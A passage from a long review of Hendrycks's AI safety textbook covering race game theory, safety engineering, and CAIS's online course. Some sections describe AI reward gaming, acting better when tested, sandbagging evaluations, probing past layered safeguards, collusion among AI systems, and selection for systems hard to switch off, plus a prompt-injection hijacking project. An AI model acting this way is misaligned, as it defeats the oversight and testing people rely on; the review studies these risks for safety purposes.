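Companies usually meet more than once, which gives them a reason to behave. Suppose each follows the strategy that Hendrycks calls "grudger": be careful until the other company rushes, then rush forever. Let d be the weight a company gives to the next round compared with this one, between 0 and 1. A company that stays careful gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3 / (1 − d) in total. One that rushes gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + d / (1 − d). Being careful is at least as good if

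3 / (1 − d) ≥ 5 + d / (1 − d)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4d, so d must be at least one half. At d = 0.8, staying careful is worth 15 and rushing is worth 9. At d = 0.2, staying careful is worth 3.75 and rushing is worth 5.25, so an impatient company will rush.

The weight d can also include the chance that there will be another round. Hendrycks gives a related rule for favours: helping someone is worthwhile if the chance of meeting again is greater than the helper's loss divided by the gain from having the favour returned. If both sides know which round is the last, cooperation collapses. Nobody can punish a betrayal in the last round, so both sides betray. That removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. This is a serious problem for AI if a company believes that the next model will put it permanently ahead, because the company will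 then see the present round as the last.

Cooperation can do well in a repeated game when the players don't know which round will be the last. The political scientist Robert Axelrod organised tournaments in which programs played the game against many partners. "Tit-for-tat", which starts by cooperating and then copies its partner's last move, often won. It almost never outscored the partner it was playing, but it earned more on average because it cooperated often. Hendrycks cautions that its success depends on the other strategies in the game, and that some strategies succeed by extortion, betraying a partner just rarely enough that the partner still does best by cooperating.

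One way out of the Prisoner's Dilemma is to change the payoffs. Normally, a suspect who betrays a silent partner goes free, while two silent suspects each serve a year. If criminals punish informers with the equivalent of three more years, a suspect who expects silence does better by staying silent too. But a suspect who expects betrayal will still betray, because that now means six years, including the punishment, rather than eight for staying silent. The punishment turns the game into a stag hunt, in which cooperation is stable only if both sides expect it. Regulation could change the payoffs in the same way for companies that skip safety tests.

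The AI race may already be closer to that game. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, accepts the model for nuclear weapons, where building them lowers each side's payoff by 1 and a side that gets them first takes 2 from the other. The essay rejects the model for AI. One reason to doubt that it fits AI is that a catastrophe would also hit the company that caused it. If this risk cut the payoff for rushing alone from 5 to 2, a company would prefer to be careful whenever its rival was. The main obstacle would then be mistrust, and inspections that let companies check on one another might be enough to overcome it.

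Hendrycks also uses an "attrition" model, in which two companies compete for a prize by bidding the risk of catastrophe they are willing to accept. The higher bidder wins if no catastrophe happens, but both companies bear the risk. He reports that they will accept a risk of up to 33% if they are equally well informed and the catastrophe is as bad as the prize is good. He then applies this figure to a race in which a company risks human extinction to save itself. This assumes the company considers extinction only about as bad as its own survival is good, a view few executives would share. The model helps show why bids rise, but the 33% figure does not describe any real company's behavior.

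Cooperation becomes harder with more than two competitors, because each can benefit from the others' restraint without holding back itself. Hendrycks describes two possible results. One is a "flash war", in which automated defence systems mistake an error for an attack and retaliate against each other faster than people can stop them. In the other, companies hand one job after another to AI to keep up with their rivals, until people can no longer steer the economy.

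He thinks more cooperative AI might not solve this. AI systems might find it more rewarding to cooperate with each other than with people, because another machine could return a favour in seconds, while people take hours. They might also offer rewards to the first country to side with them, breaking up an alliance that was trying to restrain them.

### Why bargaining fails

Both sides usually lose something in a war, so there should be an agreement that both would prefer. The chapter explains this with a lawsuit. A customer who slipped in a shop has a 60% chance of winning $40,000, and a trial would cost each side $10,000. On average, the customer would gain $14,000 from a trial and the shop's owner would lose $34,000, so both do better with any settlement between those amounts. The $20,000 range equals their combined trial costs, which a settlement avoids.

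Bad information can remove the range of settlements both sides would accept. If the customer puts the chance of winning at 90% and the owner puts it at 30%, the customer will want at least $26,000 and the owner will pay at most $22,000, so they go to court. AI could have a similar effect on countries by making it hard to judge who is stronger. A government may not know how capable a rival's next model will be, and the rival has reasons to exaggerate or hide the model's abilities.

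Agreements can also fail when everyone is well informed, because one side can't be trusted to keep them. A country that is falling behind in AI may fight now if it expects its rival to demand more later. A country that would win by striking first may attack before it knows whether its rival will. Some prizes are also hard to divide. If several countries split up the computers behind the world's most powerful AI, each might end up with something no better than it already had. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein relied on the problem of trust when they assumed that powerful AI systems would fight instead of making a deal.

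Hendrycks thinks that AI might make goods plentiful, but that people would still have reasons to fight because they would compete for status and relative power, which cannot increase for everyone at once.

### Natural selection among AI systems

The chapter's last argument is that competition among AI systems may work like evolution. The book takes its conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin, and the technical course had already covered them. These conditions don't require genes. AI systems differ from one another, developers build new ones from old ones, and some become far more widely used than others.

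The Price equation describes the result:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E_w(Δz)

Here z is some trait, Δz̄ is the change in its average from one generation to the next, and w is how much an individual spreads compared with the average. The first term on the right measures whether individuals with more of the trait spread more. The second is the average change in the trait between an original and its copies, giving more weight to individuals that spread more.

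Suppose half of all AI systems are hard to switch off (z = 1) and half are easy (z = 0), so the average is 0.5. If developers make three copies of each hard system for every copy they make of an easy one, w is 1.5 for the hard systems and 0.5 for the easy ones, and the first term is 0.25. If the copies are exact, the second term is zero, so the average rises to 0.75 and three quarters of the next generation will be hard to switch off. This can happen without anyone wanting it, since customers may have come to depend on systems that were built deep into their business.

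Hendrycks concludes that selection will tend to favour selfish AI, meaning AI that spreads at the expense of people, whether or not it intends to harm them. The equation does not establish this, because it works equally well if customers and regulators prefer systems that are easy to stop. Breeders have used the same process to produce obedient dogs. Developers can also affect the second term by redesigning each new version. Hendrycks accepts that being safe could help a system spread, but replies that only seeming safe could help it just as much. How much selection favours selfishness therefore depends on how well buyers and regulators can distinguish safe systems from those that only seem safe.

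Hendrycks's example from the industry fits the argument less well. Some of OpenAI's staff left to found Anthropic, which was meant to put safety first, and he writes that it too gave in to commercial pressure. As he acknowledges, no company died out. People changed their behaviour because they expected to lose otherwise, which the prisoner's dilemma already explains.

### Governance

The final chapter, on governance, begins with economic growth and who should have access to powerful AI. Wide access makes it more likely that a malicious or careless person will misuse it, while narrow access could let a few companies or governments censor and control everyone else. Hendrycks treats the distribution of power among AI systems as a separate issue, much as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein did when they compared one dominant AI with many.

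The chapter then moves from companies to countries and international agreements. For companies, it covers legal form, ownership, internal organisation and assurance, meaning ways to give outsiders good reason to trust a company's safety claims. National measures include safety standards, liability, special taxes, public ownership and protection against theft. Several of these would change the payoffs described in the previous chapter. For instance, a company that has to pay for the damage its model causes gains less by rushing. But governments also worry about falling behind other countries, so the same dilemma can arise between countries. Hendrycks thinks strict domestic regulation may help, because other countries can take it as a sign that the regulating country would keep an international agreement.

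Computing power gets its own section because it is unusually easy to govern. Advanced chips are physical objects, so sellers can refuse to supply them and inspectors can count them, whereas anyone can copy software. Developers also need these chips to train and run large models.

Some of the background to these chapters is now out of date. When Hendrycks was writing, OpenAI capped its investors' profits. In October 2025 it dropped the cap and became a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, controlled by its nonprofit parent. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, after the book first appeared online, and in September 2025 California passed a law that requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. International agreement has been harder to reach. The United States and Britain declined to sign the joint declaration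 at the Paris summit on AI in February 2025.

Measuring computing power has also become less informative. From late 2024, developers released reasoning models, which use much more computing power while they answer a question. A regulator who knows only how much computing power a company used to train a model may therefore underestimate what the model can do. There is still a case for tracking chips, since running these models takes chips too, but a limit on training is now less effective than it seemed.

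### Reception

In endorsements that the publisher printed with the book, three academics recommended it for different reasons. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, praised it for covering both the technical problems and the difficulty of coordination. David Krueger of Cambridge, a former guest speaker at CAIS's philosophy fellowship, called it essential for understanding the complexities of AI risk. The Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak described it as the most comprehensive statement of the case that AI poses catastrophic risks, and recommended it even to people who disagree with some of Hendrycks's arguments. Barak's comment is the most informative because it makes clear that the book argues for a position as well as introducing a subject.

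Independent reviews of the book are hard to find, so there is little outside judgement of whether it treats each discipline accurately. This matters because one machine-learning researcher is the named author of chapters on law, economics and evolution. The publisher recommends the book for advanced undergraduate and postgraduate courses, but its use at universities is unclear. Smith (2025), a CAIS programme manager, wrote in *AI Safety & Society Textbook* that the book had "already been used to teach over 500 students". Those students took CAIS's own online course. Smith offered lecture slides to other teachers but did not report how many had adopted the book.

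## Safety engineering and complex systems in the textbook

Chapters 4 and 5 of the textbook cover ways to measure and reduce risk from AI. Chapter 4, on safety engineering, expands three lectures from the 2022 course. Chapter 5 is on complex systems, which had no lecture of its own in that course. Hendrycks treats AI safety as a special case of safety engineering, which studies how accidents happen in dangerous systems of all kinds and how to prevent them.

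### Breaking a risk into parts

A simple measure of risk is the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm it would do. A volcano poses little risk if it is unlikely to erupt or if nobody lives nearby. Similarly, demonstrating that an AI system could seize control of a power grid does not prove that the risk is high, because the risk also depends on how likely the system is to try.

Hendrycks then adds two factors that describe the people in danger, and sums over every hazard h:

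risk = sum over all h of P(h) × severity(h) × exposure(h) × vulnerability(h)

On a wet floor, the probability of a fall depends on how slippery the floor is, and the severity depends on how hard it is. Exposure rises with the number of people who walk across the floor, and vulnerability is higher if those people have brittle bones.

His AI example is proxy gaming. Suppose a company rewards a customer-service AI for high satisfaction ratings, and the AI learns to get them by promising refunds that customers are not due. The company can lower each factor in turn:

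- Probability: train the AI on a goal closer to what the company wants.
- Severity: limit the size of the refunds it can promise.
- Exposure: monitor its conversations, so that staff notice the problem within an hour instead of a week.
- Vulnerability: keep enough trained staff to take over, so that the company depends less on the AI.

If each measure halved its factor, the risk would fall to one sixteenth. Hendrycks presents the formula as a guide to possible measures, not as rigorous mathematics. As in the 2022 course, the categories overlap. For example, he lists a more accurate measure of success under vulnerability, but it would also make gaming less likely.

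Some versions of the formula divide the result by people's ability to recover. Nobody recovers from extinction, so Hendrycks concludes that the risk is then astronomically large or infinite. At that point the formula no longer helps people decide which danger to work on, because an infinite result is the same whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 0.001%.

Hendrycks dislikes talk of "solving" alignment because no engineer reduces a risk to zero. He suggests aiming for a negligible risk, such as less than a 0.01% chance of existential catastrophe per century. At 0.01%, the average wait would be a million years.

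### Nines of reliability

Engineers say that a system that works 99.9% of the time has three nines of reliability. If p is the probability that the system works on any one use, the number of nines is

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

At 99%, the chance of failure is 0.01, so k is 2. At 99.99%, it is 0.0001, so k is 4. Over 10,000 uses, the first system would fail about 100 times and the second about once. An improvement from 40% to 80% is much larger in percentage points, but it only reduces failures by a factor of three, from 6,000 to 2,000.

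"About once" is an average, so the better system still has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 10,000 uses. It is also hard to show that a system is this reliable, because a tester would need about 30,000 uses without a failure to be 95% confident of four nines, and the tests would have to resemble real use. Testers cannot estimate the risk of a failure that would end civilisation by counting how often it happens.

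The measure also does not account for how much harm a failure causes. A chess program and a driverless car may both have three nines of reliability, but a mistake by the car can kill someone.

### Eight principles of safe design

Hendrycks recommends building safety into a system from the start instead of fixing problems as they appear. His eight principles apply to both an AI system and the organisation that runs it.

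| Principle | Ordinary example | Possible use with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | A handbrake as well as a foot brake | A moral parliament, so that no single theory decides |
| Separation of duties | Two people each control one of two chemicals that explode when mixed | Several narrow AI systems instead of one general system |
| Least privilege | Each chemical is in a locked cupboard | No internet or administrator access unless the task needs it |
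| Fail-safes | Lift brakes that clamp shut if the cable breaks | A switch that stops every copy of a system |
| Antifragility | An immune system that grows stronger after an infection | An AI that learns from its mistakes while in use |
| Negative feedback | Sweating, which cools an overheated body | A monitor that disconnects an AI when it gains too much power |
| Transparency | A pilot who knows how to override the autopilot | Tools that show operators how a model makes decisions |
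| Defence in depth | Masks, distance and handwashing during an epidemic | Several different safeguards at once |

Some of these principles can also create problems. An AI that keeps learning may correct its mistakes but may also learn worse behavior. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. It soon began posting racist and sexist remarks, and Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours.

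Least privilege makes an AI less useful. An assistant without access to email or payments can't misuse them, but it also can't book a trip, so developers have a commercial reason to grant more access. Hendrycks also suggests a fail-safe that stops an AI when its confidence in a decision falls too low. This would work only if the AI were well calibrated, because an overconfident system would carry on.

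Safety measures can prevent an accident or limit the damage. The designers of the Titanic divided its hull into watertight compartments to prevent it from sinking, but the ship carried too few lifeboats. Hendrycks thinks prevention usually deserves more effort, but that some should always go to limiting damage.

### Three barriers and a shared weakness

To explain defence in depth, Hendrycks imagines an AI with three safeguards. Its developer has trained it to refuse harmful requests, given it an artificial conscience, and set other AI systems to watch it. He assumes that each safeguard stops 90% of the danger that remains, so 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000, gets past all three. Each safeguard therefore adds one nine of reliability.

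This calculation works only if the safeguards fail independently. If the developer built all three from the same language model, they might share a blind spot, such as a language that the model understands badly. Suppose 5% of harmful requests are in that language and get past everything. If each safeguard still misses 10% of requests overall, it must miss about 5.3% of the others. The share that gets past all three is

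0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.050

or about 50 in 1,000 instead of one. Even a blind spot covering 1% of requests would let through about 11 in 1,000, and if the safeguards always failed together, the figure would be 100.

In all of these cases, each safeguard would succeed 90% of the time when tested separately. Developers therefore need to test their safeguards together and make them as different as possible. Hendrycks warns that layers of defence can affect each other. For example, people who avoid all contact during an epidemic may weaken their immune systems. But his calculation does not account for a shared weakness.

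### From failed parts to whole systems

Hendrycks's three safeguards illustrate the Swiss cheese model, in which each defence is a slice with holes and an accident happens when the holes line up. The bow tie model is a diagram with the accident in the middle, measures that prevent it on the left, and measures that reduce its harm on the right. If the accident is a rock climber's fall, chalk goes on the left and a padded floor goes on the right.

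Fault tree analysis works backwards from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it. A pump stops if either its motor or its power supply fails, so an engineer has to guard against both. A fire needs fuel, oxygen and heat together, so removing any one of them prevents it.

These methods help engineers find specific weaknesses, but Hendrycks writes that the field largely considers them outdated. Engineers use them to look for a chain of failed parts, but some accidents happen without any part failing. NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because sensors registered the unfolding of its legs as a landing, and the software then switched off the thrusters slowing its descent. The sensors and software had both worked as designed.

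Other problems have no clear starting point. An AI that ranks advertisements by clicks puts the most popular one at the top, where it gets even more clicks. If the AI underestimates the effect of position, a poor advertisement may stay at the top indefinitely.

Sometimes the immediate cause is also less important than the conditions around it. In 1984, a leak of toxic gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. One explanation is that workers let water into the pipes. Another is that managers had neglected safety systems and training, which made some accident likely sooner or later. The second explanation is more useful for preventing accidents at other plants.

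Nancy Leveson, an engineer who helped develop the systemic approach, criticised traditional methods in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) for confusing safety with reliability. A reliable part may do exactly what its designers specified and still cause an accident. According to lecture notes on system safety from MIT OpenCourseWare, checking components one at a time also ignores combinations of failures, can produce thousands of pages of worksheets, and works best on hardware whose faults engineers already know.

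Hendrycks then turns to accident models that consider the system as a whole. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable, or "normal", in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity means that a system has so many interactions that nobody can foresee them all, and tight coupling lets a problem in one part spread quickly to the rest. Perrow's theory also implies that redundancy can add risk, because a backup adds interactions. For instance, if two alarms contradict each other, an operator may not know which to believe.

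Other researchers replied that aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear plants have low accident rates despite their dangers. They attributed this to five habits of these "high-reliability organisations": staff report near misses, distrust simple explanations, watch operations closely, practise responding to surprises, and let the person who knows most about a problem decide, whatever their rank.

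AI developers can copy some of these habits more easily than others. A junior employee at an AI company can raise an alarm about a model. But the organisations in the original studies had used much the same technology for decades and understood it well, while AI developers release new models every few months without fully understanding the old ones. Air traffic controllers also leave extra time between landings, which loosens the coupling, so their record may not disprove Perrow's theory. Near misses don't settle the dispute either, because one side attributes them to luck and the other to good management.

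Leveson's own model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a control problem. Governments set limits for companies, managers set limits for staff, and staff set limits for machines. Each level needs accurate information about the one below.

Suppose an AI company's board forbids releasing any model that has not passed a two-week security test. Under pressure from a competitor, staff shorten the test to three days but still report that the model passed. The board now misunderstands how the company works, even though no machine has failed. An investigator using STAMP would examine the missing information and the commercial pressure, as well as the staff who shortened the test.

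The safety researcher Sidney Dekker calls a longer series of such small changes "drift into failure". Each change seems harmless, and the lack of an accident encourages people to make the next change. Hendrycks applies the idea to existential risk, which could arise from steps that need not look like existential risks by themselves. For example, a race between companies might lead one of them to spend less on security, and a criminal might then steal its model and use it to help make a pathogen.

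Systemic models can explain more than chain models, but they are harder to quantify. STAMP doesn't give the probability of an accident, so an engineer cannot use it alone to decide whether a new safeguard is worth its cost. The older methods remain useful for such decisions if the failures are familiar.

### When the average misleads

A tail event is a rare event with a very large effect, such as the 2008 financial crisis. Tail events can make an average misleading. Suppose 999 accidents cost $4,000 each and one costs $10 million. The typical accident costs $4,000, but the average is about $14,000, and the single large accident accounts for more than 70% of the total. An insurer who had seen only the 999 smaller accidents would charge far too little.

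Human height has a thin tail. The tallest 10% of people account for little more than 10% of everyone's combined height, and nobody is many times taller than average. Income from music has a long tail, with the top 1% of artists earning about 77% of it. When a distribution has a long tail, the average may change greatly even after thousands of observations.

Small errors in probability also matter more. Hendrycks describes a bet that usually wins $15 but loses $10,000 one time in 1,000. On average, it gains $4.99. If it loses three times in 1,000 instead, it loses $15.05 on average. A gambler would not quickly learn from experience which bet they face, because 500 straight wins would happen 61% of the time with the better odds and 22% of the time with the worse ones.

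Hendrycks uses "black swan" to mean a tail event that most people could not have predicted. A large earthquake in California would be a tail event but not a black swan, because people expect one eventually. The chapter also retells a story by Nassim Nicholas Taleb, the writer who popularised the term, about a turkey whose keepers feed it every day. All of the turkey's evidence suggests that people are kind, until they take it to the slaughterhouse.

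By this definition, the same event can be a black swan to some people and not to others. Hendrycks counts COVID-19 as one, although epidemiologists had warned governments for years that they were unprepared for a pandemic. Such cases call for a different remedy from events that nobody foresaw, because governments could have listened to the experts and bought protective equipment in advance.

To find dangers that nobody has thought of, Hendrycks suggests exercises in which people imagine new kinds of failure, or "red teams" that try to misuse a system before real attackers do. He also warns against waiting for more information, because with a long tail, most new observations will be ordinary and reveal little about the worst case. If precautions work, people may also conclude that they were never necessary.

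Hendrycks thinks AI is likely to produce such events because it is new, complex and increasingly connected to other systems. He therefore argues that people should need evidence that AI is safe before they deploy it, just as they should refuse to play Russian roulette without needing evidence that the gun is loaded. But he admits that evidence of safety may be impossible to find. If applied strictly, the rule could forbid almost any powerful new technology, including one that might prevent other disasters. In practice, he recommends the milder approach of releasing AI gradually and giving it no more power than it needs.

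### Why the book calls AI a complex system

People can understand a bicycle by following how each part moves the next. A box of gas has too many particles for that, but physicists can predict its pressure from averages. Neither method works well for an ant colony, because the ants affect each other too much for averages and don't interact in a fixed sequence like the parts of a bicycle. A hundred army ants placed on the ground walk in circles until they die, whereas a colony of many thousands hunts and builds bridges out of its own members.

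Hendrycks defines a complex system as one whose many connected parts together produce features that nobody could in practice work out by studying the parts separately. He lists seven signs of complexity and looks for them in neural networks:

| Sign | Example in neural networks |
|---|---|
| Emergence | Larger language models became able to do three-digit arithmetic |
| Feedback and nonlinearity | A tiny change to an image can completely change the answer |
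| Self-organisation | Training arranges the network without a plan for each part |
| Critical points | One network's accuracy on new examples rose from near zero to near 100% late in training |
| Distributed functions | Many neurons share one task, and one neuron responds to many features |
| Scalable structure | Errors fall along a predictable curve as models and datasets grow |
| Adaptive behaviour | A model can adjust to a new task after a few examples |

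The evidence for emergence is less clear than it first seemed. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many sudden jumps in ability result from how researchers score answers. If a model's accuracy on each digit of a three-digit answer rises steadily from 50% to 90%, its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 12.5% to 73%. Users may still be surprised when a model becomes good enough to complete a whole task.

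Feedback makes some systems hard to predict even when the rule is simple. The book uses an equation for an animal population, where x is the population as a share of the maximum and r is its rate of growth:

next x = r × x × (1 − x)

With r at 3.2, populations that start at 0.40 and 0.41 are almost identical after eight generations, at 0.515 and 0.514. With r at 3.8, the same starting points lead to 0.63 and 0.19. A forecaster would therefore need extremely accurate measurements to predict the second case far ahead. This equation has only one variable, so unpredictability alone does not prove that a system is complex in Hendrycks's sense.

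The companies that build AI also show many of the signs of a complex system. No one person directs all the research, an early success attracts more money, and projects continue when individual employees leave. Political systems also respond unevenly to pressure, so a campaign for AI regulation may achieve nothing for years and then succeed quickly when public opinion changes. Because one complex system operates inside another, Hendrycks expects the long-term effects of AI to be hard to foresee.

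He draws five lessons from this:

- Theory is not enough. Doctors test drugs on patients because they can't predict every side effect, and developers have to experiment too.
- A system may start to pursue a step towards its goal for its own sake. A politician who wants to improve people's lives by creating jobs may end up approving a factory that poisons them.
- A safe system may become unsafe when developers make it larger.
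- Working complex systems usually grow out of simpler ones, so careful scaling is still safer than building a large system all at once.
- No system is safe if it depends on people never making mistakes, and AI may act too quickly for people to check each decision.

The first lesson conflicts with the advice on tail events because trial and error requires a chance to try again, which an existential catastrophe would not allow. Small-scale tests reduce the danger, but according to the third lesson, their results may not hold for larger systems. Hendrycks acknowledges this and still considers gradual growth the best available option.

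He also uses failed policies to show how systems resist change. In 1989 Mexico City banned each car from the roads on certain days, depending on its number plate. Some drivers bought second cars, often older and dirtier ones, and pollution rose. The Netherlands instead built good cycle paths, and by 2018 people there made about 27% of their trips by bicycle. The comparison suggests that changing what people find convenient can work better than forbidding what they want to do. For AI, Hendrycks recommends reducing the pressure to rush as well as fixing faults in individual products.

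Calling AI complex is not enough to show which policy will work, though, since traffic was a complex system in both places. Complexity is also not always permanent. Superconductivity, in which some materials carry electricity without resistance, seemed complex until physicists explained it through pairs of electrons. Researchers might find equally useful units for describing neural networks.

### Does safety engineering carry over to AI?

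Hendrycks warns against copying procedures from rockets or power plants, because every technology has its own dangers. He thinks the general principles carry over better. In the online summary of Chapter 4, he describes these principles as lessons from managing systems such as aeroplanes and nuclear power plants.

Critics have doubted even this more modest claim because of how developers make AI. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) accepts that some software safety methods are useful, but notes that they assume people have explicitly programmed the system's control structure. An engineer can read an autopilot's code to see what it will do if a sensor fails. A neural network's behaviour comes from training, so there may be no single instruction for an engineer to find.

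These methods are even harder to apply to an AI that acts strategically. Inspecting a wing doesn't change a crack in it, but an AI that recognises a test may behave better during the test than afterwards, as some models did in the deception tests of 2025. Its test results would then be weak evidence of how it behaves when it detects no monitoring.

This is a particular problem for reliability figures. Three independent barriers that each stop 90% of attempts together let through one in 1,000. An AI that could try 1,000 unrelated ways around them would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. If it could work out beforehand which attempts would fail, it might need only one.

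Other principles suit a strategic AI better. Separation of duties and least privilege limit what even a dishonest employee can do. The textbook also distinguishes ordinary hazards from "threats", which are hazards with hostile intent. Organisations have already dealt with people who hide their plans from the colleagues checking them, although an AI may work faster than any employee, and many copies of it may run at once.

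System safety researchers think looking only at the model is the larger mistake. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues that safety depends on the model, the people who use it and the institutions around them, and that writers on AI had yet to absorb Leveson's lessons. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) makes a similar case in reply to the International AI Safety Report, a government-commissioned review of the science.

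*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) is named after AUC, the measure that CAIS had taught students to use for comparing detectors. It argues that many approaches to AI safety only make a product work better, and leave front-line developers or customers responsible for the remaining harm. This criticism applies whether or not a model has plans of its own, since a hospital, for example, can misuse a model that is accurate and perfectly obedient.

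Others have tried the methods directly on advanced AI. Most of this work uses STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a hazard analysis method that Leveson developed from STAMP. An analyst lists the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, then maps who controls what and what feedback each controller receives. Next, the analyst looks for unsafe actions, such as a command that comes too late or isn't needed, and works out how each could happen.

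*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies the method to frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) identifies timing as a particular difficulty, because AI can act much faster than people. For example, an agent could send 1,000 mistaken payments a few seconds before an operator presses the stop button, even if the operator, the button and the network all work normally.

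Traditional practice can also expose gaps in arguments about strategic AI. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examined a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Part of the case was the claim that an AI could not cause harm by scheming (secretly working against its developers) if it lacked stealth and an understanding of its own situation.

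The reviewers were surprised that nobody had shown that every path to harm required both abilities. Engineers in other industries usually list the hazards and the paths to them before arguing that each is under control. The complete safety case made up for this gap by going through the paths and adding further safeguards. An established method therefore improved an argument about the kind of AI that critics thought it could not handle.

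The method still needs trustworthy information. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives two requirements from one hazard. Safeguards must always match the model's actual abilities, and if the model outgrows them, the operator's system must detect this and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. These rules are sensible when testers can measure the model's abilities. But if a model deliberately does badly on the tests, the company may choose safeguards that are too weak and fail to detect the mismatch.

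## The online course and its participants, 2024 to 2026

In spring 2024, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) invited people to study its new textbook together in an online course with the same title, AI Safety, Ethics, and Society. The course was free and required no technical knowledge. CAIS wanted students and professionals, especially those working out how to contribute to the field through research or another career. It expected them to spend about five hours a week on the course alongside a job or degree.

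CAIS advertised a stipend for the technical course in 2022 and 2023, but not for the online course. The lack of a stipend probably excluded some people who could not afford to study unpaid, and it also meant nobody had a financial reason to enrol and copy the work.

### Format and dates

For the first nine weeks, participants read the textbook, watched recorded lectures and discussed both in small groups with a facilitator. They then had four weeks for a project of their own, such as a short piece of research. The whole course took about 65 hours, compared with at least 40 for the earlier eight-week technical course and 270 to 360 for the 2022 summer programme.

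Sixty-five hours is not much time for a book whose eight chapters have 488 pages. A participant who read them all in nine weeks would have covered about 54 pages a week. At 20 pages an hour, the reading would take around 2 hours and 40 minutes a week, leaving a little over two hours for the lectures and the discussion. A newcomer to both machine learning and game theory might well have needed longer.

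CAIS ran or announced four rounds:

| Round | Dates | Length | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | July to October 2024 | 13 weeks | 240 |
| Spring 2025 | 19 February to 9 May 2025 | 12 weeks | Not announced |
| Summer 2025 | 23 June to 14 September 2025 | 12 weeks | Not announced |
| Winter 2025 | 3 November 2025 to 1 February 2026 | 13 weeks | Not announced |

The format changed little. In 2025 the project still took the last four weeks of each round, so the two 12-week rounds had eight weeks of reading and discussion instead of nine. The winter round was a week longer, perhaps to allow for the holidays. CAIS also promised a certificate that year to everyone who finished, which it had not mentioned when it launched the course.

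### How many people took part

The figure of 240 comes from the Center for AI Safety's review of 2024 and counts all participants, whether or not they finished. About 60% of the 2022 scholars finished their programme, and the same rate would give about 144 graduates of the online course. The true number could be well above or below that, because the scholars' programme was paid and nearly full-time, while the online course was part-time and for volunteers.

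Neither the review nor CAIS's calls for later rounds give the number of people who applied, were accepted or finished. CAIS said the participants came from many disciplines and countries, but did not say how many were students, engineers or civil servants, or where they lived. Without this information, readers cannot tell how selective the course was, or whether it mainly reached the non-technical readers for whom Hendrycks wrote the book.

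If Smith's 2025 figure of more than 500 students is based on the same counting method as the earlier review, more than 260 had joined since the first round.

Participants have written little about the course in public. One reader of the 2024 review thanked CAIS in a comment and said the course had helped them understand the field better. Someone who still reads an organisation's newsletter after taking its course is likely to have enjoyed the course, so the comment is weak evidence of what the other 239 participants thought.

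### The appeal to political scientists

CAIS aimed some of its recruiting at particular professions. On 17 May 2025, a CAIS employee wrote to the mailing list of the European Political Science Association (EPSA), seeking academics and professionals in political science and international relations. Edson (2025), in *AI Safety Opportunity for Politics and IR Researchers and Professionals*, argued that military and economic uses of AI could upset the balance of power between countries and threaten peace. Edson added that people who already studied such problems could help shape international norms for AI, and that the course would show them how to apply their skills.

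CAIS had made a similar offer to machine-learning researchers in 2022, and now extended it to people who study treaties and wars. The textbook had more material relevant to them than the technical course did, including chapters on bargaining and international governance. An expert on arms control might learn little from the explanation of why bargaining fails, but would probably need the chapter on how AI works.

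Edson repeated the appeal under the same title on 3 October, a week before applications closed for the winter round. Both messages introduced Hendrycks as an adviser to the AI companies xAI and Scale AI. Edson offered this as a credential, and it suggests that Hendrycks has inside knowledge of the industry. A political scientist might also have wanted to know about these roles because part of the course is about how governments should regulate such companies.

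There is no public count of how many political scientists applied. The messages show whom CAIS was looking for, but not whom it found.

### What participants made

The best evidence of what people did on the course is a selection of projects from the spring and summer rounds of 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *Featured Projects* names five "best projects" and three honourable mentions. Sorted by their titles, half are technical:

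| Kind | Project | Participant | Round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | "Gauss-Newton Under Adversarial Attacks" | Marshall Jiang | Summer |
| Technical | "AgentGraph", on detecting control-flow hijacking in multi-agent systems | Sachit Malik | Summer |
| Technical | "From Scores to Trust", on a rubric for confidence in benchmarks | Devina Jain | Spring |
| Technical | A test of long-term ethical decision-making in current models | Niall Dalton | Spring |
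| Policy | "Empowering Insiders to Ensure AI Safety" | Joseph Chiarenzelli | Spring |
| Policy | "Trained in China 2030", on the centralisation of computing power | Alexander Golubski | Spring |
| Policy | "What if we just…didn't build AGI?" | Nate Sharpe | Spring |
| Philosophical | "Do AI systems reason?" | David Rischel | Summer |

Malik addressed a security problem that has grown as companies let several AI agents pass work to one another. An attacker who hides an instruction in a web page that one agent reads may be able to change what the whole group does next, which is called hijacking the control flow. Malik proposed detecting this with a graph, a diagram of points and the links between them.

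Chiarenzelli's project was about people who work at AI companies, who are often the first to know when a developer has cut a test short. Golubski took the textbook's point that computing power is easier to govern than software and applied it to the possibility that China might bring its computing power under central control.

The title of Rischel's project refers to the "stochastic parrot", a phrase that Emily Bender and colleagues made famous in 2021. It describes a language model as stringing together likely words without understanding them. How seriously one takes the risk that such a system could plan against people depends partly on whether that description is fair, although a system could do damage without understanding anything in a human sense.

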